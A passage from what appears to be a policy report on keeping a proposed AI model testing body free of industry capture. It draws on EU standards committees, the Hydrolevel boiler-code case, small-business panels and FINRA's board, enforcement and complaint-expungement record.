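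Both counts could be roughly right. If ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) is correct that the committee has more than 300 experts, the campaigners found fewer than half of them. The Commission's total includes officials, and perhaps freelance consultants who call themselves independent. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the questionnaire results are on a members-only platform. ANSI, by contrast, requires committees to disclose members' names, affiliations and interest categories to interested parties on request.

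Votes probably matter more than headcounts. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, while the EU-funded groups representing consumers, unions, environmental interests and small businesses don't. A multinational can join several national bodies through its local offices. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Civil society often has few members on the national committees. It had two of the 89 on the British committee and about 4% on the French one.

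The European Commission answers that writing these standards takes technical expertise from industry, and that the companies that will use them have good reason to take part. It also funds the outside groups' work on standards of all kinds, with an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer group and €366,000 for the unions' group. Some of the groups hold influential posts, including the small-business group, which leads the working group drafting the risk-management standard.

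The campaigners wanted JTC 21 to adopt rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI developers altogether. That objection to those rules is fair, but publishing members' affiliations would not exclude anyone.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions. The ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and summarised the decision in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The ombudsman found no maladministration, partly because the Commission reviews the standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

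Industry does not always prevail in JTC 21. According to one expert on the committee, large American technology companies pushed hard for it to adopt an existing international standard on managing AI. That standard covered risks to the organisation, not the risks to people's health, safety and rights that the AI Act addresses. The committee decided to review it line by line rather than adopt it, and the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the purpose. Civil society may have contributed to this outcome, but Commission officials and other experts were in those meetings too.

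### The code of practice, the forum and the panel

The AI Act leaves much of the detail for general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, drafted the code between late 2024 and July 2025. The Commission received 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part.

Developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's later report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, argues that large technology companies used their position to weaken the rules. The Commission replied that developers were the ones who would have to follow the code, and that all participants would receive minutes of the workshops. Two of the chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver, defended the first draft as a way to make mostly foreign developers reduce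 risks they are "uniquely placed to address".

The final code asks developers to let independent evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions, and Meta refused to sign it. Developers evidently didn't get everything they wanted. But outsiders can't tell whether that is because of civil society, the chairs or the Commission, or what the code would have contained without the workshops.

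The AI Act also created two permanent groups of outsiders. The advisory forum includes industry, start-ups, academia and civil society, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. It meets at least twice a year, gives advice and publishes an annual report. The scientific panel has up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. It can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model and ask the Commission to demand information from the developer.

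The panel has the more useful powers, but it has no seats reserved for civil society. The Commission chooses the members of both groups and doesn't have to follow their advice. It can also decide not to act on an alert, so requiring it to publish its reasons would make the panel stronger.

### Do outside comments change decisions?

Businesses seem to have more influence than other commenters on US federal rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with how each rule changed between the draft and the final version. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses asked for, but not towards what other interest groups asked for. Businesses also had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

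These were mostly low-profile rules, with roughly 50 comments each. The pattern suggests that a comment period alone does not give everyone equal influence, though it doesn't prove capture, because businesses may have pointed out real mistakes.

One possible explanation is that businesses supply better evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea using responses to 40 federal requests for comment related to AI. They removed more than 10,000 short submissions, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

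For comments of the same length, civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations also cited more than individual companies, so some of industry's evidence may reach officials through them. Among commenters who were checked for self-citation, more than half cited their own organisation's work at least once, and businesses did not stand out.

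The study measures what commenters supplied, not whether officials used it. A weak argument can also come with a long list of references. Tran and colleagues describe separate research by Love on 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies referred to comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court.

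Civil society does not obviously lack published evidence, but much of the important evidence in AI testing is unpublished and belongs to the developer. An outside group could send the testing body many research papers and still not know what happened when the developer tested its own model.

### How California pays outside groups

California has long paid public-interest groups to take part in cases about electricity, gas and other utilities. Early in a case, a group representing customers tells the state's Public Utilities Commission that it intends to claim its costs. It has to show that taking part without payment would be a significant financial hardship and, after the decision, that it made a "substantial contribution", for example because the commission adopted at least part of one of its arguments. The commission can then award it reasonable fees for its lawyers and experts, which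 the utility pays and recovers through customers' bills.

This lets a small group hire the kind of expert a utility can easily afford. The main drawback is that the money comes late and may not come at all. A group that spends $200,000 on a case, with a 60% chance of being repaid in full and otherwise nothing, loses $80,000 on average. In 2013 the state auditor found that the commission often missed its 75-day deadline for deciding claims.

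The rule also rewards groups for changing the decision, which would be a poor fit for AI testing. An expert who spends a month checking a biological test and finds it sound has done useful work, even though the testing body changes nothing. A testing body could pay half of an agreed budget in advance and the rest for competent work, whatever the conclusion. The money could come from a levy on developers. Someone other than the testers should approve the payments, so that critics do not depend for their pay on the people they criticise.

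### Expertise, donors and delay

Some outside representatives may not understand the tests, which is the most obvious objection to including them. A consumer advocate, for example, probably can't judge whether a model's attack on a computer network was original. Paid experts can fill much of that gap. Some decisions need less technical knowledge, such as how many harmless questions a model may refuse to block one dangerous answer.

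A harder problem is that outsiders may depend on someone else's money. Academics often need developers' grants and computing power, and this kind of influence came up in ten of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. Philanthropists can have strong views about AI too, and several groups that seem independent may share one donor. The testing body could publish each representative's funders and apply ANSI's one-third limit to donors, so that no donor's grantees hold more than a third of the outside seats.

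Outsiders may also slow urgent work. JTC 21 has been slow, though civil society was not the only cause. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the argument over the international standard delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and that some people involved suspected large companies of delaying on purpose. In late 2025 the committee adopted a calendar with "strictly timeboxed" periods for resolving comments, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation coordinates.

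Tight deadlines are hardest on volunteers, so a testing body that sets them should also pay academics and civil society representatives for their time. The body can avoid most of the delay of including them if they take part when it writes its methods and reviews past results, instead of voting on each model a few days before its release.

### A board seat or a right to object?

A funded right to see evidence and object would probably do more to prevent capture than a single board seat. The other members can outvote a lone outsider, confidentiality rules may stop the outsider from explaining the disagreement to anyone else, and the body can still advertise that civil society was represented. A group with funding and access can hire an expert, examine the results and file an objection that the body has to answer in writing. If the answer is poor, the group can appeal to a panel. The expert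 would need a security clearance to examine secret material.

People can only object to something they know about. If a board never funds a test for some danger, there may be no draft to comment on and no result to challenge. The board also chooses the director and sets the budget. Seats for academics and civil society are therefore most valuable for deciding what the body works on, which is where Wei and colleagues' interviewees most often saw companies exerting influence. Letting any two board members put a proposal on the agenda, and requiring the board to publish its reasons for any rejection, would give academics and civil society some influence over those decisions without a majority.

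## Voice, costs and exemptions for smaller developers

Smaller developers could also ask for seats on a testing body, but unlike academics and civil society groups, they would be writing rules for their own products. Like the largest companies, they may want lenient tests, but a strict test can hurt them more. A company with many products can absorb a test's cost and sell its older models while it waits for a result. A start-up with one model may be unable to do either, and its larger rivals gain customers if it gives up.

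Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need for a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers mostly lack these resources.

### The charge that testing protects incumbents

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made this charge on 13 September 2026, the day after Dario Amodei called for companies to slow down and coordinate. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accuses the dominant American laboratories of using fear to win a say over everyone else's rules, and calls their plan "a wolf in sheep's clothing, a cartel by any other name". Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, had warned in July of a world where "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier".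 A blog post, Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, sets out the mechanism in most detail. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. A test costs about the same whatever the developer's size, so it weighs most on small developers.
2. The largest developers would pay for the testing body and help to write its tests.
3. They profit when a test delays a smaller rival or drives it out of the market.
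4. Companies that profit from a rule and help to write it will tilt it in their own favour.

The first premise is broadly right, though the testing body can change who pays. The second premise describes both leading American plans. Demis Hassabis wants independent experts on the board, but he would also have the body develop its first tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs" and build its own secret tests later. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would go further, since three developers would set it up without government oversight.

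The third premise is harder to judge. Each of the three companies might prefer to see the other two delayed, because they compete for the same customers. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that such fierce competitors could sustain a cartel, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg does not want to join one. But the three companies could compete with each other and still agree on a test that outsiders struggle to pass.

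Nobody can yet check the fourth premise, because the Standards Authority has not written a test. Tech Trenches argues that the bias can arise without bad faith, since an industry will influence any regulator that it funds and equips. If so, the result might not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires intent, but it could still force a start-up to close.

Gomez also has a stake in the rules, since Cohere sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries and could lose business if its competitors write them. Cohere also releases open-weight models, including its most powerful, Command A+, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*.

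One of Gomez's historical parallels is useful whatever the motive. In 1975 the SEC gave three credit rating agencies official status for its capital rules, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Gomez links this barrier to the agencies' disastrous ratings of mortgage securities. The evidence for that link is weak, because issuers also chose and paid the agencies, and could have shopped around more easily if there had been more of them. But the parallel does show why the Standards Authority, which plans to certify auditors, should publish its criteria.

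The word "cartel" normally means competitors who agree to fix prices or limit what they sell. Writing a safety test together is far from that, but agreeing on how fast to develop AI is closer, and Gomez objects to both. Four consumers have already sued over the alleged slowdown, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made an illegal agreement. They base the claim on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

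### A $5 million test

Suppose the same test costs every developer $5 million per model. A company earning $50 million a year would spend 10% of its revenue on each test, while one earning $10 billion would spend 0.05%, a share 200 times smaller.

Now suppose five of the large companies and the small one each need a test, and they split the $30 million total in proportion to revenue. The small company earns about 0.1% of the group's revenue, so it pays about $30,000.

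| | Each pays for its own test | All six share the bill by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Small company | $5 million (10% of revenue) | About $30,000 (0.06%) |
| Each large company | $5 million (0.05% of revenue) | About $5.99 million (0.06%) |

Each large company would pay about $1 million more, which it would hardly notice. Sharing the bill through a levy on revenue removes most of the unfairness in the test fee without making the test easier. Companies that have raised billions from investors but sell almost nothing would need a separate rule, since they would otherwise be tested nearly free. For example, the levy could count spending on training as well as revenue.

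A levy doesn't cover the work a developer's own staff do for testing. If five engineers spend three months preparing a model and answering the testers' questions, a company with 20 engineers loses 25% of its engineering capacity for that time, while a company with 2,000 loses 0.25%.

### Does exempting non-frontier models answer the charge?

Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, "say from startups or academia", and let any organisation qualify as a frontier developer by meeting the benchmarks. This would suit most start-ups, which don't train anything close to a frontier model, but it would work less well for three groups.

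Companies just below the threshold face a jump in costs if they cross it. Suppose a developer's model earns $20 million a year, and an improved version would earn $24 million but need a $5 million test. The developer makes $1 million more by leaving the model as it is. Random variation in test scores can also push a model over the threshold when it belongs below it. The testing body could reduce the jump by paying for a developer's first test and phasing in the developer's other duties over a year.

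Hassabis's framework could cover both open and closed frontier models, but open-weight projects have a different problem. A month's wait would delay both kinds of developer, but thousands of people may adapt an open-weight model after its release, and some will train away its safeguards. Volunteers could not have every adapted version tested, yet exempting them all would miss the dangerous ones. The testing body could deal with much of this before release by trying to remove the safeguards itself and judging the model by what it can do without them. The original developer would then need only one thorough test, and people making ordinary changes would need none. A change that substantially increased a dangerous ability would still need a new test.

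Firms that build on other companies' models gain little from an exemption. Legion LegalTech had trained no frontier model, but its product depended on Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off in June because of the Commerce Department's order. Such firms need notice where possible and a right to be heard when a model they rely on may be withdrawn. They also need to know who must test a customised version. Hassabis's framework classifies models by their scores, so a start-up that lightly adapted a frontier model could in principle be classed as a "Frontier Lab".

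An exemption also does not address Gomez's main complaint, which is about who chooses the benchmarks. Nobody has chosen them yet, and they would determine whether Cohere has to take the tests. An exempt company could still lose customers if the largest developers' standard came to define a "safe" model and the company's own model had no certificate.

### How a competitor used a safety code against Hydrolevel

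The clearest precedent for that fear comes from the boiler industry. A boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so it needs a device that cuts off the fuel in time. For decades McDonnell & Miller (M&M) dominated the American market for these cutoffs. In the mid-1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a version with a short time delay, so that surges and bubbles in the water wouldn't trigger it by mistake. In early 1971 it won an important customer from M&M, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

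The safety code for boilers came from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with more than 90,000 members. The code was advisory on paper, but 46 states had adopted it. John James, a vice-president of M&M, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what James did next:

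1. James and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for an insurer. James and Hardin helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, worded to get a negative answer.
2. Another M&M executive signed the letter. ASME followed its routine and passed it to Hardin, who could reply without consulting the subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as "unofficial".
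3. Hardin wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. This ignored an obvious solution, which was to place the device higher so that the fuel stopped in time despite the delay.
4. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. M&M's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

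Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James chaired the subcommittee, and he helped shape ASME's answer. In June 1972 the society clarified that the code did not forbid time delays, but customers stayed wary. ASME investigated in 1974, after a Wall Street Journal article, and concluded that all its officials had behaved properly. James's part in the letter came out only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee.

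Hydrolevel sued for antitrust violations. Before the trial, it had to sell everything but the lawsuit at salvage value. M&M settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000 (Hoke, 2011, *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*). ASME refused to settle because it didn't think it should answer for volunteers who had acted without its permission.

The Supreme Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that customers had believed the letter because it carried the society's reputation, and that only the society could supervise everyone who used its name. If it were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to supervise them. The dissenters thought the ruling unfair to a non-profit that answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, when the companies that gained from the fraud had paid so little. The trial court had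 awarded more than $7 million, and ASME eventually faced a judgment of $4.5 million, according to Hoke.

James's position had been valuable to M&M for years. In 1973 one of its executives recommended keeping James on because of his skill in getting code-writing bodies "to 'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and linked that skill to M&M's market share of over 70%.

### What this implies for jointly written AI tests

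Suppose an engineer from Google chairs a committee of the Standards Authority and writes to a customer that a start-up's safeguards don't meet the standard. If the engineer was trying to help Google, the authority could be liable even if its board knew nothing about the letter, and calling the advice "unofficial" would not be a defence.

The Hydrolevel ruling doesn't stop competitors from writing safety standards together. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that nobody in the case was challenging a good-faith interpretation with reasonable support in health or safety. A start-up whose model fails a sound test would therefore have a weak case. The case would also be slow. Hydrolevel waited 11 years from the harmful letter to the final ruling on liability and was out of business long before then.

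Prevention would help a start-up more. After the scandal, ASME began publishing its interpretations, and the extra scrutiny led it to correct a few of them. An AI testing body could do the same, with the author's name and employer on each interpretation. It could also bar a developer's employees from answering questions about a rival's model, and require two people without ties to developers to approve each answer.

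AI companies' attempt to change antitrust law could weaken the threat of liability. They have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Lawyers also disagree about whether safety cooperation needs any exemption, a question that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors in November.

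If Congress grants an antitrust exemption, it could cover a specific pause under government supervision but not decisions about competitors' models. A start-up in Hydrolevel's position could then still sue.

### Small-business panels in the United States

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration must consult small organisations before publishing a draft rule that is likely to affect many of them significantly. The agency forms a panel with officials from two other government offices, one of which advocates for small businesses. The panel shows the plans to representatives of small organisations and has 60 days to report on their advice. The agency must consider the report but can reject the advice.

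*Observations from Small Business Review Panels* (2016), by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined four of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's panels, all on mortgage rules. GAO interviewed 57 of the 69 small business representatives who took part. More than three-quarters said the bureau's materials had helped them prepare, but two-thirds said there was too little time for at least one topic. While 36 thought the bureau had at least partly considered their comments, only seven were satisfied with the final rules.

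The last number is a poor measure of whether the panels worked, because Congress had required these rules and businesses seldom like rules that raise their costs. The answers also don't show how many of the representatives' suggestions were good.

Larger companies can use such panels too. *Gaming the Rules* (Weatherford and White, 2014), written for an advocacy group that favours strong regulation, examined 20 panels and found that trade associations nominated "small business" advisers and helped write their comments. When the workplace safety agency planned to limit exposure to a toxic form of chromium, an industry group called the Chrome Coalition nominated 14 advisers, including its chairman. The agency tried to exclude the chairman and another nominee, and the coalition threatened to sue.

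Weatherford and White judged that the panels had weakened protections in at least eight of the 17 rules that agencies had completed, though some of those changes may have removed needless costs. Their evidence about who took part is more solid, and it suggests that publishing each representative's employer, investors and sponsors before the first meeting would be a simple precaution for AI.

### Advice and lower fees at the European Medicines Agency

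The European Medicines Agency opened an office for small companies in December 2005. A company qualifies if it has fewer than 250 employees and its turnover or assets are below a set limit. The office guides companies through the procedures and helps translate product information. Under the original rules, a qualifying company got 90% off the fee for scientific advice and could wait to pay its application fee until the agency had decided. It owed no application fee if it had followed the agency's advice and the drug still failed.

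The advice may help companies more than the discount does. *Factors associated with success of market authorisation applications* (2010), by Jan Regnström and colleagues, examined 188 applications that the agency decided between 2004 and 2007. Larger companies succeeded more often. Getting scientific advice made no clear difference by itself, but companies that followed it did much better. Companies that follow advice may also be better run, so the study can't show how much the advice helped. The office opened only about halfway through that period, so these results are weak evidence about the office.

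The European approach suits AI testing better than the American panels in one respect, because it helps small companies meet the standard without changing it. An AI testing body could explain how to set up a model for testing, lend computing power and let developers practise on retired questions. The people who give this help shouldn't also judge the model, since they might be reluctant to fail a company that had followed their advice. They also shouldn't have access to questions still in use.

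### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | What it solves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | All direct costs, for models below the threshold | Dangerous models from exempt developers, and the jump in cost at the threshold |
| Lower fees | Most of the bill for the test | The developer's own staff time and the wait |
| Technical help | A shortage of specialists and computing power | The cost of fixing a model that fails |
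| Reserved seats | The absence of small developers when the body writes its rules | Larger members can still outvote them |

Lower fees and technical help are the safest choices because neither lets a dangerous model through. Reserved seats deal with Gomez's complaint more directly, and FINRA already sets aside some board seats for small firms. But small developers may vote with the large ones for lenient tests, so their seats should count towards the industry's share of the board, not the public's.

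The body also has to define a small developer carefully. Hassabis offers board seats to "open-source representatives", a term that could easily include very large companies. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in support of open-weight models, and BetaKit reported that Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed it. Eligibility for a reserved seat should therefore depend on a company's size and ownership as well as how it releases its models. A start-up that gets most of its money or computing power from one of the largest developers should not qualify.

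### Size thresholds and capability thresholds

The main safety objection to exempting small developers is that they can build dangerous models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot, which is far smaller than Google, released Kimi K3, a model that almost equalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Kahn reports that many people suspected Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If a company can catch up that way, its revenue and staff numbers are a poor guide to what its models can do.

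The cost of reaching a given ability also falls quickly. Tech Trenches cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training becomes about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in four years. Tech Trenches warns that a fixed threshold will therefore apply to ever smaller developers, and calls for the rules for updating it to be set in public. This concern is fair for benchmarks that only measure general skill, but a threshold for when a model can help someone make a pathogen should apply to any developer that reaches it, however small.

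Raising the testing threshold as the frontier advances can protect small developers from needless tests, but it creates a gap in safety. Suppose the body tests only models close to the frontier. A model that could break into hospital networks would need a test in 2026, but an equally capable one from a start-up in 2029 might be exempt because the frontier had advanced. The later model would still be dangerous if hospitals had not improved their defences by then. The body could raise its general threshold regularly but raise the threshold for a particular danger only when it has evidence that the danger has fallen.

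Size is still a good guide to what a developer can afford. A law can therefore use capability to decide which models need testing, and size to decide who pays and how much paperwork each developer must do. California's SB 53 instead assigns the heavier duties by revenue, so a small company with a dangerous model would escape them.

A capability threshold for testing requires somebody to assess every model to find out whether it meets the threshold. A cheap first screen would reduce the cost. Suppose 100 small developers each have a new model. Giving every model the full $5 million test would cost $500 million. If a $50,000 screen cleared 90 of them and the other ten went on to the full test, the total would be $55 million. The screen would miss some dangerous models, so the body should set a low threshold for requiring the full test and occasionally give that test to a model the screen had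 cleared.

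## How the safeguards have worked at FINRA

FINRA has most of the safeguards described so far. Public members outnumber industry members on its board, smaller firms have reserved seats, and no firm pays its own examiner. A firm that loses a case can appeal to a government agency and then to a court. Hassabis modeled his AI plan on FINRA, so FINRA's record is the closest thing to a test of these safeguards working together.

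### The board and its funding

FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* sets this public majority and allows 16 to 25 governors. An SEC order (2008) lists the ten industry seats and measures a firm's size by its number of registered persons, the staff licensed to deal in securities.

| Part of the industry | Seats | How governors get the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms (500 or more registered persons) | 3 | Large firms elect them |
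| Mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms elect them |
| Small firms (1 to 150) | 3 | Small firms elect them |
| Stock exchange floor, independent or insurance-linked brokers, investment companies | 3 | Appointment |

Governors can serve no more than two three-year terms in a row, according to Private Banker International. Fixed seats prevent either small or large firms from controlling elections. About nine in ten member firms are small, so they would control an election in which every firm had one vote, while large firms would control one in which votes depended on staff numbers.

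The public governors have only a narrow advantage. One FINRA announcement describes a board of 22. Subtracting the ten industry governors and the chief executive leaves 11 public governors, exactly half the board, so they need support from the chief executive or an industry governor to win a disputed vote.

Some public governors may also see things much as the industry does. *FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, found that many public governors had joined the board after long careers in securities, and that investor advocates rarely got seats. PIABA's members make their living from claims against brokers, but anyone can check the governors' careers. The Council on Foreign Relations article mentions a similar concern about "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from the public's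 priorities.

Member firms pay for FINRA, mostly through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. An unhappy firm can't take its fees elsewhere, because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member. FINRA therefore depends on the industry as a whole but not on any one firm, much as the FDA depends on the drug industry.

FINRA must also file its rule changes with the SEC, which usually invites public comments before deciding whether to approve them. When FINRA proposed publishing the names of high-risk firms, the brokerage group Cetera warned that the stigma could cause a firm to fail, while PIABA supported the plan. FINRA answered the comments in a letter to the SEC, and the change took effect in June 2023.

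### From hearing panel to court

A contested disciplinary case can go through four stages:

1. A hearing panel decides whether the firm or broker broke the rules. It normally consists of a FINRA hearing officer and two people who work or have worked in the industry.
2. The National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeal body, can uphold, change or reverse the decision. In 2008 the SEC approved changes that brought the council's industry seats closer to the pattern of the board's, as a later notice by the SEC (2009) records. The council also has non-industry members, but under FINRA's *Article I Definitions* these can include employees of companies that issue securities.
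3. The SEC reviews the case, mainly on the evidence FINRA has collected.
4. A federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision.

The later stages mostly protect the accused. On appeal, the SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty but can't increase it, and a customer who thinks FINRA was too lenient has no equivalent right of appeal.

### Is FINRA too gentle with large firms?

Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting the brokerage firms that fund it ahead of investors. Whistleblowers have complained that it does little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance.

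A hypothetical firm illustrates Bennett's point. If it saves $10 million a year by neglecting compliance and pays a $15 million fine every third year, it comes out $15 million ahead over three years. A large enough fine, or a high enough chance of getting caught, would remove the profit.

FINRA punishes many firms and individuals. In 2018, it brought 921 disciplinary actions, ordered $61 million in fines and $25.5 million in customer compensation, expelled 16 firms and barred 386 individuals from the industry. In 2021, it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of the company's revenue the previous year, and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in compensation.

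A regulator could bring hundreds of cases against small firms and still treat large ones leniently, so these figures don't settle the argument. In June 2026 FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York firm with nine brokers, for churning (trading excessively in customers' accounts to earn commissions). The firm was already "dead in the water", according to *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (Kelly, 2026). One such case can't show whether FINRA is biased. To test for bias, researchers would need to compare how FINRA treated similar violations at firms of different sizes, including the cases it dropped.

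FINRA is considering changes to its enforcement process after outside recommendations. Experts quoted in Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* expect more transparency for firms, more chances for them to defend themselves early and easier credit for cooperation. These changes may all be fair, but they address firms' complaints, not Warren's or Bennett's.

### The "restricted" label

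FINRA's Rule 4111 covers firms that have a troubling history or employ many brokers who do. Every year FINRA counts six kinds of events or ties for each firm, such as pending complaints and brokers who recently worked for an expelled firm. It adjusts the counts for the firm's number of registered persons and compares them with thresholds for firms of similar size. FINRA may label a firm "restricted" and require it to set money aside in a locked account if the firm reaches at least two thresholds, including at least one that doesn't concern pending matters.

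Nine months after FINRA gained the power to publish the restricted-firm label on BrokerCheck, no firm had it, according to SLCG Economic Consulting's search of nearly 3,400 active firms' records (Rozen, 2024, *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms*). Kahn said SLCG's analysis of public data suggested that at least 13 firms should have had the label. FINRA would not say whether it had restricted any firms, only that the process was "ongoing".

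SLCG often provides expert witnesses for investors' lawsuits, and it couldn't see everything FINRA could. Even without producing any labels, the rule may have changed firms' behaviour. A firm that meets the criteria for the first time can avoid the label by cutting staff within 30 business days, and Rozen found that firms had been dismissing brokers with bad records since 2022. But the dismissed brokers could look for work at other firms, and investors couldn't tell which firms had narrowly avoided the label.

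On 23 February 2026 FINRA applied the label to Spartan Capital, a firm that had already used its one chance to cut staff, and told it to deposit $1,851,000. Spartan asked for a hearing, and on 14 July FINRA's deputy chief hearing officer, Carla Carloni, sent the case back to the department that had made the decision. Her ruling, *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026), gives a rare view of how the department reaches its results.

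The department had counted 12 pending events among 110 registered persons, or 0.109 per person, against a threshold of 0.05. Carloni told it to recheck the dates and numbers and to reconsider whether some events belonged in the count. Seven of the 12 would have to be removed for Spartan to fall below the threshold, so the errors may not change the outcome. FINRA has also accused the firm of fraud in a separate case, according to AltsWire's *FINRA Charges Spartan Capital CEO and CCO With Fraud*.

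The deposit calculation was harder to defend. Rule 4111 lists what the department must consider but gives no formula, so staff had developed their own. They set a range based on the firm's revenue and pay over eight quarters, placed the firm within it by answering three questions about the firm's staff, controls and past inspections, and then considered unpaid claims. The official in charge testified that they wanted a method that was "consistent, repeatable and fair", but none of these steps appears in the rule.

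In October 2025 the department set the deposit at $1,135,000. Six weeks later it raised the figure by 63% without giving a reason. Its software had used the wrong eight quarters, but Spartan did not know this when it met the department in January. The firm also brought 12 months of financial records, unaware that the department was looking at 24.

Spartan's appeal rights worked at least in part, because an official inside FINRA found the mistakes and required a new meeting. Spartan also had to deposit no more than a quarter of the money while it waited, a useful compromise between suspending a decision and enforcing it in full. But the remand came more than 13 months after FINRA measured the firm's record. An AI testing body that published its thresholds but kept the rest of its method private could easily put a developer in the same position.

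### Erasing complaints with nobody to object

FINRA runs BrokerCheck, a public database where investors can look up a broker's employment and disciplinary history. Brokers can ask an arbitrator to erase, or expunge, complaints by customers and firms. FINRA calls this an "extraordinary remedy", but arbitrators granted 70% of requests between 2007 and 2016, according to Kiplinger's *Vetting a Broker Is Harder Than It Looks*.

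In *Deleting misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) collected 6,660 requests from those years, covering about 12% of the complaints that customers and firms had made. When arbitrators ruled on the merits, they sided with the broker 84% of the time. That rate could have an innocent explanation, since FINRA posts many complaints without verifying them and brokers may mostly contest the false ones.

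The brokers' later conduct suggests that the complaints arbitrators erased still contained a useful warning. Brokers who had a complaint erased were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to face new allegations. Earlier research that Honigsberg and Jacob cite found that brokers with misconduct on their records were more than five times as likely to offend again. Because the first figure is lower, arbitrators may have picked out the weaker complaints to some extent.

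Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether winning an erasure makes brokers behave worse. FINRA's computer draws a random list of possible arbitrators for each case, and some lists have more lenient arbitrators than others. This let them estimate the effect on brokers whose success depended on the draw. Among these brokers, those who won had about 0.31 more years with new allegations, including allegations they later erased, than those who lost. Most of the increase came from further successful erasures, so brokers may partly have learned how to use the procedure again.

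In many cases nobody argued for keeping the complaint on the broker's record. A broker could file a claim against their own firm without naming the customer, and the firm might welcome the complaint's removal. Such cases rose from 59 in 2015 to 545 in 2018, according to a report by securities lawyers described in InvestmentNews' *Securities lawyers call on Finra to halt expungement process*. Arbitrators granted 81% of the requests to remove complaints in 2018, down from 93% in 2015.

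The selection of arbitrators also favoured the broker. In a typical case, each side could strike up to four names from a list of ten and rank the rest, but a customer who was not part of the case could not strike any. Honigsberg and Jacob did not isolate the effect of having no opponent in the case, but their results fit the concern about appeals that only one side can bring.

FINRA tightened the procedure in October 2023. When a broker brings a case separately from a customer's claim, three randomly chosen arbitrators now hear it and must all agree, and state regulators can take part. A testing body could face the same problem if a developer asked it to withdraw an incident report. Someone other than the developer should have the job of arguing that the report is accurate.

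### Can a private body expel a firm before the government reviews the case?

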